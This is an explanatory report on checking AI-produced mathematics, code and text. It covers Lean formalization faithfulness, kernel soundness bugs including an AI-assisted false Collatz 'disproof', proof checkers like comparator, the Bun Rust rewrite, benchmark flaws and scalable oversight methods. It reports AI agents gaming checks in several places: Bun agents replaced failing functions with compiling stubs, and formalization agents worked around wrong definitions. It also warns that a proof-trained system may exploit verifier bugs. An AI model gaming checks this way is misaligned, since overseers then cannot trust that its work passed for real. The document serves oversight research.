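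Most statements rest on much more than arithmetic. Guu's own formal statement of the Moonshine conjecture takes three lines, but it uses objects from two large libraries with too many definitions to inspect quickly. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) translates a logic textbook into Lean, and even one early lemma relies on 79 declarations from eleven different items in the book.

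### How often formal statements are faithful

A formal statement is *faithful* if it matches the claim that people meant to make. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that only about 43% of proved statements are faithful. The finding comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which studied when Lean could be trusted to judge a language model's answers. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 378 short-answer problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Another small model, designed for writing code, translated the leading answers into Lean statements, and the system then tried to prove them.

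This produced 314 proved statements, which a program sorted into categories. About 40% were true calculations and 33% were other true statements, such as claims about divisors or the existence of a number. Another 23% were trivial identities of the form $X = X$. A single annotator then read 45 examples drawn from the different categories. All six calculations in the sample were faithful, but none of the six other true statements were. For a problem whose answer was 129, the system had proved that there is a number greater than 125 that equals 129. It could have proved the same about 130, so the proof was no evidence for the answer. Weighting each category by its size gives an estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful, nearly all of them calculations.

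Six examples per category are too few for a precise estimate. Six faithful statements out of six are compatible with a true rate as low as 61%, and none out of six with a rate as high as 39%. Bourigault and colleagues describe the audit as diagnostic. The figure also covers only one small model's translations. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that automated checks of faithfulness are imperfect, but it doesn't measure how well those checks work.

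In the same experiment, proved answers were less reliable when few of the model's solutions led to one. When at least three quarters did, the most common proved answer was correct 96% of the time, compared with 20% when fewer than a quarter did, though the 20% figure is based on only about ten problems. Lean can't prove a faithful statement of a wrong answer unless its kernel fails, so the wrong answers point to bad translations.

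Audits of other systems have found higher error rates. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean, on a random sample of benchmark statements. One reviewer judged 36 of 58 outputs (62%) faithful, counting statements that didn't compile as failures. A language model that judged the same outputs agreed with the reviewer on 43. In *FormalEvolve* (2026), people checked statements that a model had approved as faithful, 50 from each of three translation methods. They confirmed 42 or 43 for each method, so about one in seven approved statements were not confirmed.

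In *M2F* (2026), by contrast, a human expert compared formal statements with the originals in textbooks and a paper, and found nothing to correct. That could reflect a better system, easier material or a more lenient reader. A second, independent audit of the same statements would help show which.

### Six person-months on a logic textbook

One wrong definition can spoil everything that people or agents later build on it, and audits of separate statements don't measure that damage. Feng and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 to translate their logic textbook into 4,076 Lean declarations, totalling 85,000 lines. Human experts, all co-authors of the paper, spent about six person-months on the project. They tracked more than 600 issues and themselves rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems, even though agents had already drafted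 and checked the text. The 30% isn't an error rate, since an expert may rewrite a correct definition to make it clearer or easier to use.

One mistake involved a rule for proving that something is true of everything. To show that every $x$ has some property, a logician can prove it for an arbitrary $y$, provided the argument assumes nothing about $y$. The textbook gives this condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, the rule turns "if $y$ is even, then $y$ is even" into "if $y$ is even, then every number is even", which is false when $y$ is 2.

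Lean accepted the definition, because people are free to define a bad system of logic and study it. The trouble appeared only when an agent tried to prove a theorem about the system and kept failing on the cases that involved this rule. It couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert eventually traced the failures to the missing condition.

Agents that inherited a wrong statement tended to work around it, much as the Meta team's agents did with the Bender–Knuth involution. Each workaround added more unfaithful statements, until the experts had to discard the whole chain and start again from the source of the error. Agents also missed assumptions that the textbook had stated many pages earlier and wrote definitions so loose that later lemmas became trivial.

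To catch such errors sooner, the system tested each declaration before other proofs relied on it, by trying to prove it false or to find an absurd object that satisfied a definition. After a repair, the system redid the dependent proofs and checked that the new declaration wasn't stronger than the textbook's claim.

Simple tests can catch some of the same errors. For `IsPrime`, a supervisor could ask a worker to prove that 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime and that 0, 1, 4 and 9 are not. The definition would fail at 2. It would pass if the only tests were 5, 7 and 11, so it's worth including the smallest and most unusual cases.

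### Reading a small core and translating it back

On Prove2Me, people have to read only a project's goal, definitions and milestones. The captain's agent drafts these before the project opens, when the captain can change them and has to confirm each one individually. The captain may let an agent write the Lean but has to do this audit personally. A moderator also reviews the project before it goes live.

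Many captains can't read Lean, so the platform provides a *read-back*. A separate agent receives the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but not the source. It translates them into ordinary mathematics, and the captain compares the translation with the source. Since the agent hasn't seen the source, it can't copy in a condition that the formal statement omits.

Chen and colleagues show a read-back from a project on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The formal statement is that, for whole numbers $n < M$, some set of different numbers from $n+1$ to $M$ has the product $n!$ exactly when some set from the same range has the product $M!/(n!)^2$. With $n = 3$ and $M = 6$, the sets are $\{6\}$, whose product is $3! = 6$, and $\{4, 5\}$, whose product is $720/36 = 20$. According to the read-back, the statement assumes only $n < M$ and not $n \ge 3$, so it includes $n = 0$. Either set may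 also be empty, and the two sets need not be complementary. The captain can then decide whether the formal statement means the same as the source.

Some projects also have models do the comparison. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) first removes AI-written comments from the Lean code, because they might mislead the judge. It then uses two different models to run four checks, two comparing the code directly with the original and two comparing a blind translation of the code with the original.

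*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) compares a formal statement with the textbook's by checking whether each implies the other. If they imply each other, the formal statement is faithful. If only the formal statement implies the textbook's, it is stronger, which is acceptable. If the formal statement doesn't imply the textbook's, it generally fails. For example, "No `IsPrime` number is a perfect square" would fail because it doesn't cover 2 and 3.

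The method can still fail if a translator reads `IsPrime` and writes "prime" without checking the definition. The two sentences would match, and a second model might make the same mistake. *M2F* allows models to help sort statements but leaves acceptance to a human because reviewer models can fail in the same ways.

### Axioms, check marks and trusted copies

Lean's editor displays blue check marks beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the marks appear even if the proof relies on an earlier lemma whose own proof was left unfinished with `sorry`. The gap appears as `sorryAx` in Lean's list of the axioms the theorem depends on.

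A complete proof normally uses at most three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` selects an element from anything that isn't empty. `Quot.sound` allows mathematicians to treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because a worker can declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that compiled code did part of the calculation outside the kernel, so the supervisor has to trust the compiler too.

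The check marks can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The security company found the problem while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. The error was in a function that extracts part of a piece of text, not in the kernel, and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. People can also skip the build. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) about faulty proofs from the AI company DeepSeek, Yury Kudryashov suspected that nobody had compiled the final versions normally in Lean, which would have caught the fault.

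`lean4checker` guards against some of these problems by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. For proofs from untrusted workers, Lean's documentation recommends comparator, the tool that Anthropic and Buzzard ran on the Fermat proof. The supervisor writes the theorem in a trusted file, usually with `sorry` as its proof, and the worker supplies the real proof in a separate file. The supervisor also lists the permitted axioms, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index. Comparator builds the worker's file in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little harm. It then checks, outside the sandbox, that the theorem statements in the two files match, and runs the proof through the kernel.

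Loreaux's joke would fail this comparison, because the trusted file gives powers their usual meaning. In the Fermat project, Anthropic compared the result with Mathlib's statement, which the agents had not written. Trusted copies can also settle arguments over claimed proofs of open problems. In another Zulip Chat Archive discussion, a participant proposed writing such files using only Mathlib's definitions, so that everyone has the same clear target. But comparator can't check whether the trusted statement is the right one, so a matching proof will pass even if the supervisor's own file contains the faulty `IsPrime`.

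### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel itself has accepted a false proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`.

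Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour, according to their postmortem (quoted in skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). They released the corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day.

The bug involved *inductive types*, whose definitions list the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because this definition mentions trees inside another type, the list, the kernel creates an auxiliary type to check it. If such a definition contained an argument that none of the listed ways of building values used, the argument disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. The kernel could therefore accept an invalid expression, which could lead to a proof of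 `False`, from which any theorem follows.

Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel. To exploit the bug, someone had to send the definition to the kernel directly, using code that generates Lean code, so an ordinary proof was unlikely to trigger it by accident. But Lean's documentation advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, and a system trained to get proofs accepted may find and exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem.

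The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Comparator offered no protection by itself. Nanoda, the separately written kernel, did check the argument that Lean's had skipped. Yet the Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because that version had a different bug. It failed to verify part of an expression that extracts a component from a larger object, and the false proof placed such an expression where Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

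A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for inductive types was adapted from the original. A second kernel is therefore most useful when it is written independently. It also has to be current, since the early July versions of Lean and nanoda would both have accepted the Collatz file. Important proofs should be rechecked after each security fix to the kernels. Unlike checking the statements, this takes computing time but no mathematical judgement.

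Other kernel bugs were found around the same time. Patrick Hulin found one, which didn't affect comparator, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records its fix on 22 July. Later Lean Language Reference release notes describe further fixes, including some for bugs that could make comparator accept an invalid proof unless the supervisor also ran an outside kernel such as nanoda. Lean's public test collection now includes *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which checks whether other kernels reject the invalid definition from the Collatz case.

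## Software built from separately checked parts

Few programs come with a proof that a kernel could check. Programmers rely mainly on type checking, tests and review by a colleague. Some also prove that a function meets its *contract* (its precondition and postcondition), which takes more work. Every part of a program can pass any of these checks and the program can still fail, if the parts were written with conflicting assumptions that the checks don't cover.

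### Metres and feet

Suppose a delivery drone has to stay below 400 feet, which is about 122 metres. One programmer writes `height`, which calculates the drone's height from its sensors and returns it in metres. Another writes `too_high`, which takes a height in feet.

```
def height(sensors: Sensors) -> float:
    ...                  # returns metres

def too_high(h: float) -> bool:
    return h > 400       # h is in feet
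```

Each programmer tests their own function, and both functions are correct. Given sensor readings from a drone at 150 metres, `height` returns 150. Given 399 and 401, `too_high` returns false and true. The flight software then calls `too_high(height(sensors))`, which passes a height in metres to a function that expects feet. At 150 metres, or 492 feet, it compares 150 with 400 and lets the drone keep climbing. The drone can reach 400 metres this way, more than three times the 400-foot limit.

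A type checker accepts this call because `height` returns a `float` (a number with a decimal point) and `too_high` takes one. If the programmers had defined separate `Metres` and `Feet` types, the type checker would have rejected the call before anyone ran the program. Defining these types takes a few lines of code and protects every other call too, but it won't help if somebody labels a sensor reading in feet as `Metres`.

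A test that runs the functions together can also catch the mistake, but only at heights between 122 and 400 metres. The combined program correctly returns false at 50 metres and true at 500 metres, so a programmer who tests only a very low and a very high value will miss the error. Testing just above the legal limit will find it.

A reviewer would find nothing wrong with either function alone, but might notice the problem when reading the call if the names or comments mention units.

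With contracts, the mistake shows up as a statement that nobody can prove. Let $a$ be the drone's true height in metres. The postcondition of `height` is that its result equals $a$. The precondition of `too_high` is that its input equals $a/0.3048$, since a foot is 0.3048 metres. The call passes the result of one straight to the other, so the verifier has to prove

$$a = \frac{a}{0.3048},$$

which is true only on the ground. But suppose the programmers had written weaker contracts, in which `height` returns a number that isn't negative and `too_high` requires one. The verifier would then accept the call, and the drone would still fly too high.

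| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types | Each value is of the kind that the code using it requires | Defining precise types | Wrong values of the right type |
| Tests | The code gives the expected results on the inputs tried | Writing tests and keeping them up to date | Other inputs, and mistakes in the expected results |
| Review | A reader found no serious problem | Skilled attention to every change | Whatever the reader overlooks or doesn't see |
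| Proof against a contract | The code meets the contract on every input the precondition allows | Writing the contract and helping the verifier | Anything the contract omits |

### Tests that reject correct work

A set of tests is a specification written as examples, and it can be wrong like any other specification. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare models. Each problem describes a real issue in a public Python project. The model changes the code without seeing the tests and solves the problem only if every test then passes. When OpenAI put the set together in 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

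Many unfair problems remained. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. For example, one problem asked for type information to appear in diagrams, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One fix to a mathematical function had repaired three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the models covered only one.

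The engineers looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The 138 problems make up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those, but other work has found many. In *VeriBench*, Miranda, Daruru and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly had to strengthen coding benchmarks, and that each stronger version exposed bugs in code that had passed the one before.

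Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes, which it had seen in training, so its pass isn't evidence that it could solve the problem from the description. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that set for flawed problems too.

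Assigning six engineers to each problem is far too expensive for everyday tests. But a supervisor can choose which tests to check in the same way, by reading a test closely when several competent workers keep failing it.

### More code than reviewers can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025. By April 2026 the average had slightly more than doubled to 44.3, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as written by AI.

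The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and they were longer, with a median of 61 changed lines instead of 35. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. Nearly all of the drop was in reviews with written comments, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comments stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without commenting. As the share reviewed by humans fell, AI tools reviewed more, going from 19% of pull requests to 84% by the end.

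This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed and acted on quickly, so they would miss a security hole that nobody has found, or code that will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such problems.

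It is also hard to tell how much of the extra output came from AI, because developers chose when to start using the tools and the most productive ones started early. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46, though estimates varied widely across methods. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools.

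In the open-source AI projects where reviewers now comment less per line, Bodkin and colleagues found that people still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before. A supervisor who tracked only that share would have seen no change. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

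### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because many of its crashes came from mistakes in handling memory. Rust's compiler usually rejects such mistakes, which Bun had until then relied on tests and careful reviewers to find. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the 535,496 lines of code in eleven days in May 2026, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising them.

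Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Agents then worked out when the program should free each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a shared table. After a trial on three files, Sumner divided the work by file. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and their only job was to find reasons why the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but freed a piece of memory while another library was still using it.

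At this point two reviewers had checked every line, but none of the program worked. The agents had to untangle circular dependencies among about a hundred packages, and the compiler then listed about 16,000 errors. Sumner divided the work by package, with up to 64 agents fixing the errors. Once the program compiled, he divided the work by command, and then by failing test. He changed the division as new checks became available, since reviewers could compare single files with their originals before the program ran, but could not test it until then.

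Sumner had asked the agents to get every package to compile, and some did so by replacing functions that contained errors with *stubs*, which have the right name and types but don't do the job. Stubs compile just as finished functions do, so the compiler didn't catch them. Other agents wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both habits stopped within hours.

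The main check on the finished program was Bun's existing test suite, which could test the Rust version unchanged because it was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. On Linux it had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. On 14 May the new version passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and merged the change, which was more than a million lines long. He had read much of it, but far from all. The agents' work would have cost about \$165,000 at list prices. He estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

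By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a programmer had written a check that also added a file to a list:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
```

An agent translated `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent. Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and everything inside its brackets out of the version that users receive. The code inside the brackets added a file, so without it a feature that reloads web pages during development broke in some projects, though it still worked in the version that developers use for debugging. Another agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which is fewer than some real projects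 have.

A full pass showed that the new program gave the expected result in every case someone had thought to test. It didn't show that the new program behaved like the old one in other cases, or that the old one was right. Sumner lists 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes from the last Zig version, which had been tested with the same suite.

Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model that did the work, so his account isn't independent. Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed one part of it, that Anthropic ships the new version to its own customers. He searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Only further use and testing can show how many bugs remain.

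### Contracts that have to fit together

A proof covers every input, including those nobody would have thought to test. The classic example is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). In 2009 a team in Australia finished a proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet a formal specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. Nearly half of that time went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The team had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct.

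Later tools automate more of the work. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, the programmer writes a contract beside each function, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. The verifier often needs hints, such as a *loop invariant* (a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats). *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) found that supplying these hints can take a lot of work and that the amount is hard to predict.

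Language models have made writing proofs much cheaper. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) took 849 proof tasks from verified systems written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of them, at an average cost of about \$14. On 460 tasks without ready-made lemmas, it completed 87% at \$52 each. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) found that models proved more when given only the material a proof depends on than when given the whole project.

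Before code can be proved to meet a contract, someone has to write the contract. wal.sh's *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a set of notes on a talk about proofs of this kind, claims success only for fixed specifications that people wrote. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested whether models could write the contracts themselves. They built programs from two to five functions, with the output of one becoming the input of another, and used a model to produce a version of each program that Dafny could verify. They then deleted the contracts and asked other models to restore them. The best model succeeded on 2% of these programs when allowed eight attempts at each, whereas on earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had produced code that passed the verifier more than 58% of the time.

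One failure involved a function called `digitSum`, which adds up the digits of a number. The code was correct, and so was the next function, which required an input that wasn't negative. But the model had left one line out of the contract for `digitSum`:

```
ensures result >= 0
```

Anyone who reads the code can see that a sum of digits is never negative. But the verifier uses only the contract of `digitSum` when it checks the next function's input, and the contract didn't state this, so the verifier rejected a program that would have worked. To know that the contract should include this guarantee, the writer has to know what the next function needs. In the 2025 version of the paper, Xu and colleagues sorted 900 failures and attributed 39% to contracts that didn't carry enough information from one function to another. In another 22%, the model's contracts or hints contradicted the code.

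The drop from 58% to 2% probably overstates the difficulty of joining functions. At least one of the earlier benchmarks used a different task, in which models filled in hints inside a function that already had a contract. Xu and colleagues also picked functions with complicated control flow. A fairer comparison would have the same models write contracts for the same functions, first separately and then joined. The models in the 2025 version, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also much weaker than today's. The newer high scores don't show whether current models would do better, because they come from tasks that supplied the contracts.

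A model that writes its own contracts can also make them too weak, like the first specification of the sorting routine. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that code may still verify against such contracts. Tests can help catch this problem, and the Dafny case studies used them mainly to check specifications, since the proof already covered the code. Suppose the postcondition of `too_high` were only that it returns true or false. A supervisor could use the verifier to try to prove, from that contract alone, that the function returns true for 500 feet. The proof would fail, and the supervisor would know to strengthen the contract.

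Where formal contracts take too much work to write, models can write contracts in ordinary language and check each function against those of neighbouring functions. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tried this on programs with known memory errors. Compared with checking each program as a whole, this method reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96 without missing any errors, but increased those of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 63 to 137. No formal verifier checks these ordinary-language contracts, so if one leaves out a condition, the checks on every function that relies on it may repeat the mistake.

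## Work that needs human judgement, and training models on it

Someone has to read the text to judge whether a summary is fair, a medical answer is sound or a research report is worth acting on, because no kernel or test suite can check this. A supervisor with hundreds of such texts can still divide the reading, and the smallest convenient piece is a single claim.

### Checking a text claim by claim

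The checker splits the text into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, finds the relevant passage in the source, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the source. For example, the sentence "Sales in Norway fell last year because of the dock strike, but they have since recovered" contains four claims: sales in Norway fell last year, there was a dock strike, the strike caused the fall, and sales in Norway have since recovered. The last claim replaces "they" with "sales in Norway" because someone who saw only the original clause wouldn't know what "they" meant. The third claim is easy to miss. If someone lists the fall and the strike but not the link between them, a checker can confirm both without checking whether the strike caused the fall.

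The method is good at catching invented details but can miss omissions. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a model that scores each statement in an AI-written note of a doctor's appointment. In one example, a statement prescribing ibuprofen, ice packs and a neck brace, all made up by the AI, scored 0.007 out of 1. The same note left out an MRI scan, but the statement scores couldn't reflect this because no statement mentioned the scan. The system therefore also scores whether the section on each complaint is complete, and the section missing the scan scored 0.11.

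Even when the claims can be checked, the results may not show which answer is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had a model break answers to difficult two-option questions into separate facts. A program searched the web for support for each fact, and the model used the results to choose an option. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

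### A misleading summary with no false sentences

Suppose a hospital gives 200 people with back pain a new tablet and another 200 a dummy tablet. After six weeks, 120 people in the first group feel better, and so do 118 in the second. Thirty people stop taking the real tablet because of nausea, compared with two who stop taking the dummy. An AI system summarises the report:

> The trial followed 400 people with back pain for six weeks. Of those who took the tablet, 60% felt better. Nobody needed hospital treatment. A course of tablets costs \$20, compared with \$300 for physiotherapy.

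A checker with the full report would pass every sentence. But the summary omits that 59% of the people on the dummy also felt better, so most readers will conclude that the tablet works, which the trial gives no reason to think. The summary also gives the wrong emphasis, because its only sentence on safety is about something that didn't happen, while 15% of the patients felt too sick to continue. Readers may also infer from the last sentence that hospitals could save money by replacing physiotherapy with tablets, although the trial didn't test physiotherapy. A checker could have marked that conclusion as absent from the source if the summary had stated it, but here readers draw it themselves.

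A supervisor can catch the omission by checking from the source to the summary. Somebody lists what any reader of a trial needs to know, such as the result in both groups and how many people dropped out, and a checker looks for each item in the summary. The list specifies what the summary must contain, so a missing item fails a local check. This works well for medical trials because they resemble one another. For an unusual investigation or a novel, somebody has to read the source to write the list, which the supervisor was hoping to avoid.

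Another test is to give the summary to one doctor and the full report to another, and ask both whether they would prescribe the tablet. If they disagree, the summary probably misleads, though the test won't show which sentence is responsible.

### Checkers who already know the answer

People who check a worker's claims usually know what the worker concluded, and this affects what they find. In the first of two studies by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a language model, which they knew was right most of the time. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The participants spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time, slightly less often than if they had copied the model's answers.

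Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options, which is roughly a one-round version of debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but those who read them did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about twenty minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned an extra \$15 for each correct answer.

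Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. But most claims in a wrong answer may be true. Suppose a typical background claim is true in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A checker who is 75% confident in an answer should become only 76% confident after confirming such a claim. Checking a claim on which the options differ is more useful. One question asked for the Lojban for "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two translations differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. A checker would learn more from looking up those two words than from confirming the rest of the sentence.

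Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of those participants. This group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps, but a supervisor can easily ask some checkers to commit to a judgement before seeing the worker's. The models in these studies date from 2023. Checkers who know a model is right 99% of the time would have even more reason to expect to agree with it.

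### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge of several fields, so no single specialist can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using such judgements to measure an AI system's accuracy.

Each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The supervisor picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the supervisor has the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the supervisor has ruled out one wrong answer, and every wrong answer was equally likely to be ruled out.

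Let $A$ be the system's accuracy and $q$ the share of these "no" questions on which it avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. When the system is right, it always avoids that answer. When it is wrong, it has chosen that answer with probability $1/(K-1)$. So

$$1 - q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)(1-q).$$

If there are four possible answers and the system avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, we can calculate its accuracy as $1 - 3 \times 0.1 = 70\%$ without anyone knowing the right answer to any of these questions.

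The estimate is noisier than one based on right answers. To match that estimate's precision, the supervisor needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many questions, which is about 3.9 times as many in this example. With sixteen possible answers and a system that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues had this problem when they asked a model to choose which of sixteen industries Japanese companies belonged to, based on their financial reports. On a small set of reports, the estimate from exclusions alone was 11%, compared with 19% from right answers. On a collection of medical abstracts, where the model was far more accurate, the two estimates were 69% and 70%.

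The researchers generated the exclusions in these experiments from known answers, so the experiments tested the arithmetic but not the specialists. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. In the example with four answers, if 2% of the exclusions wrongly rule out the right answer, the estimate falls from 70% to 66%. The method also measures only average accuracy, so to accept a particular diagnosis, a supervisor would need specialists to rule out all the others and would have to be sure the list was complete.

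Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways to combine model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, so such partial judgements can be used to improve a system as well as measure it.

### Iterated amplification

A more ambitious idea is to use judgements of parts to train a model on questions that nobody can answer alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called their method *iterated amplification*. It repeats a cycle:

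1. A person receives a hard question and asks a copy of the model a subquestion. After reading the reply, the person asks another, and after a fixed number of subquestions writes an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person, including which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies. This saves the person from having to answer thousands of questions.
3. The imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions, with copies of the main model still answering the subquestions.
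4. The main model learns to give the same answers directly, without subquestions.

The improved model then answers the subquestions in the next cycle, so the person and the copies can answer harder questions together. At the start, the model's replies are random and the person can answer only easy questions, but the model learns to answer those.

One of the paper's test problems amounts to following a parcel around a room of 64 people, each of whom always hands it to the same person. To find out who has the parcel 13 passes after Ines, the person asks the model who has it six passes after Ines. If the answer is Omar, the person asks who has it six passes after Omar, then looks up one more pass. In general, if the model can follow up to $k$ passes, the person and model together can follow up to $2k+1$, and the model then learns to do this alone. If it starts with single passes, its range can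 grow to 3, 7, 15, 31 and finally 63.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems of this kind, using a program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

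Errors can grow from one cycle to the next. If the model answers subquestions correctly 99% of the time, its answer to a question that depends on two of them is correct about 98% of the time. If nothing corrected these errors, five doublings would reduce accuracy to $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%. The model still learned the five test problems, but those have exact rules that a model can learn perfectly.

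The paper acknowledges that its experiments don't show whether people can divide real questions this way. It gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Copies of the model could estimate the costs, look for risks and work out which passengers each design would serve badly. The person would then decide how much each consideration matters, and the model would learn those value judgements by imitation. Christiano and colleagues argue that the division doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can learn something as long as the person and the copies together do even slightly better than one copy alone. Ought's volunteers, who divided questions by hand, often didn't achieve even that small an improvement.

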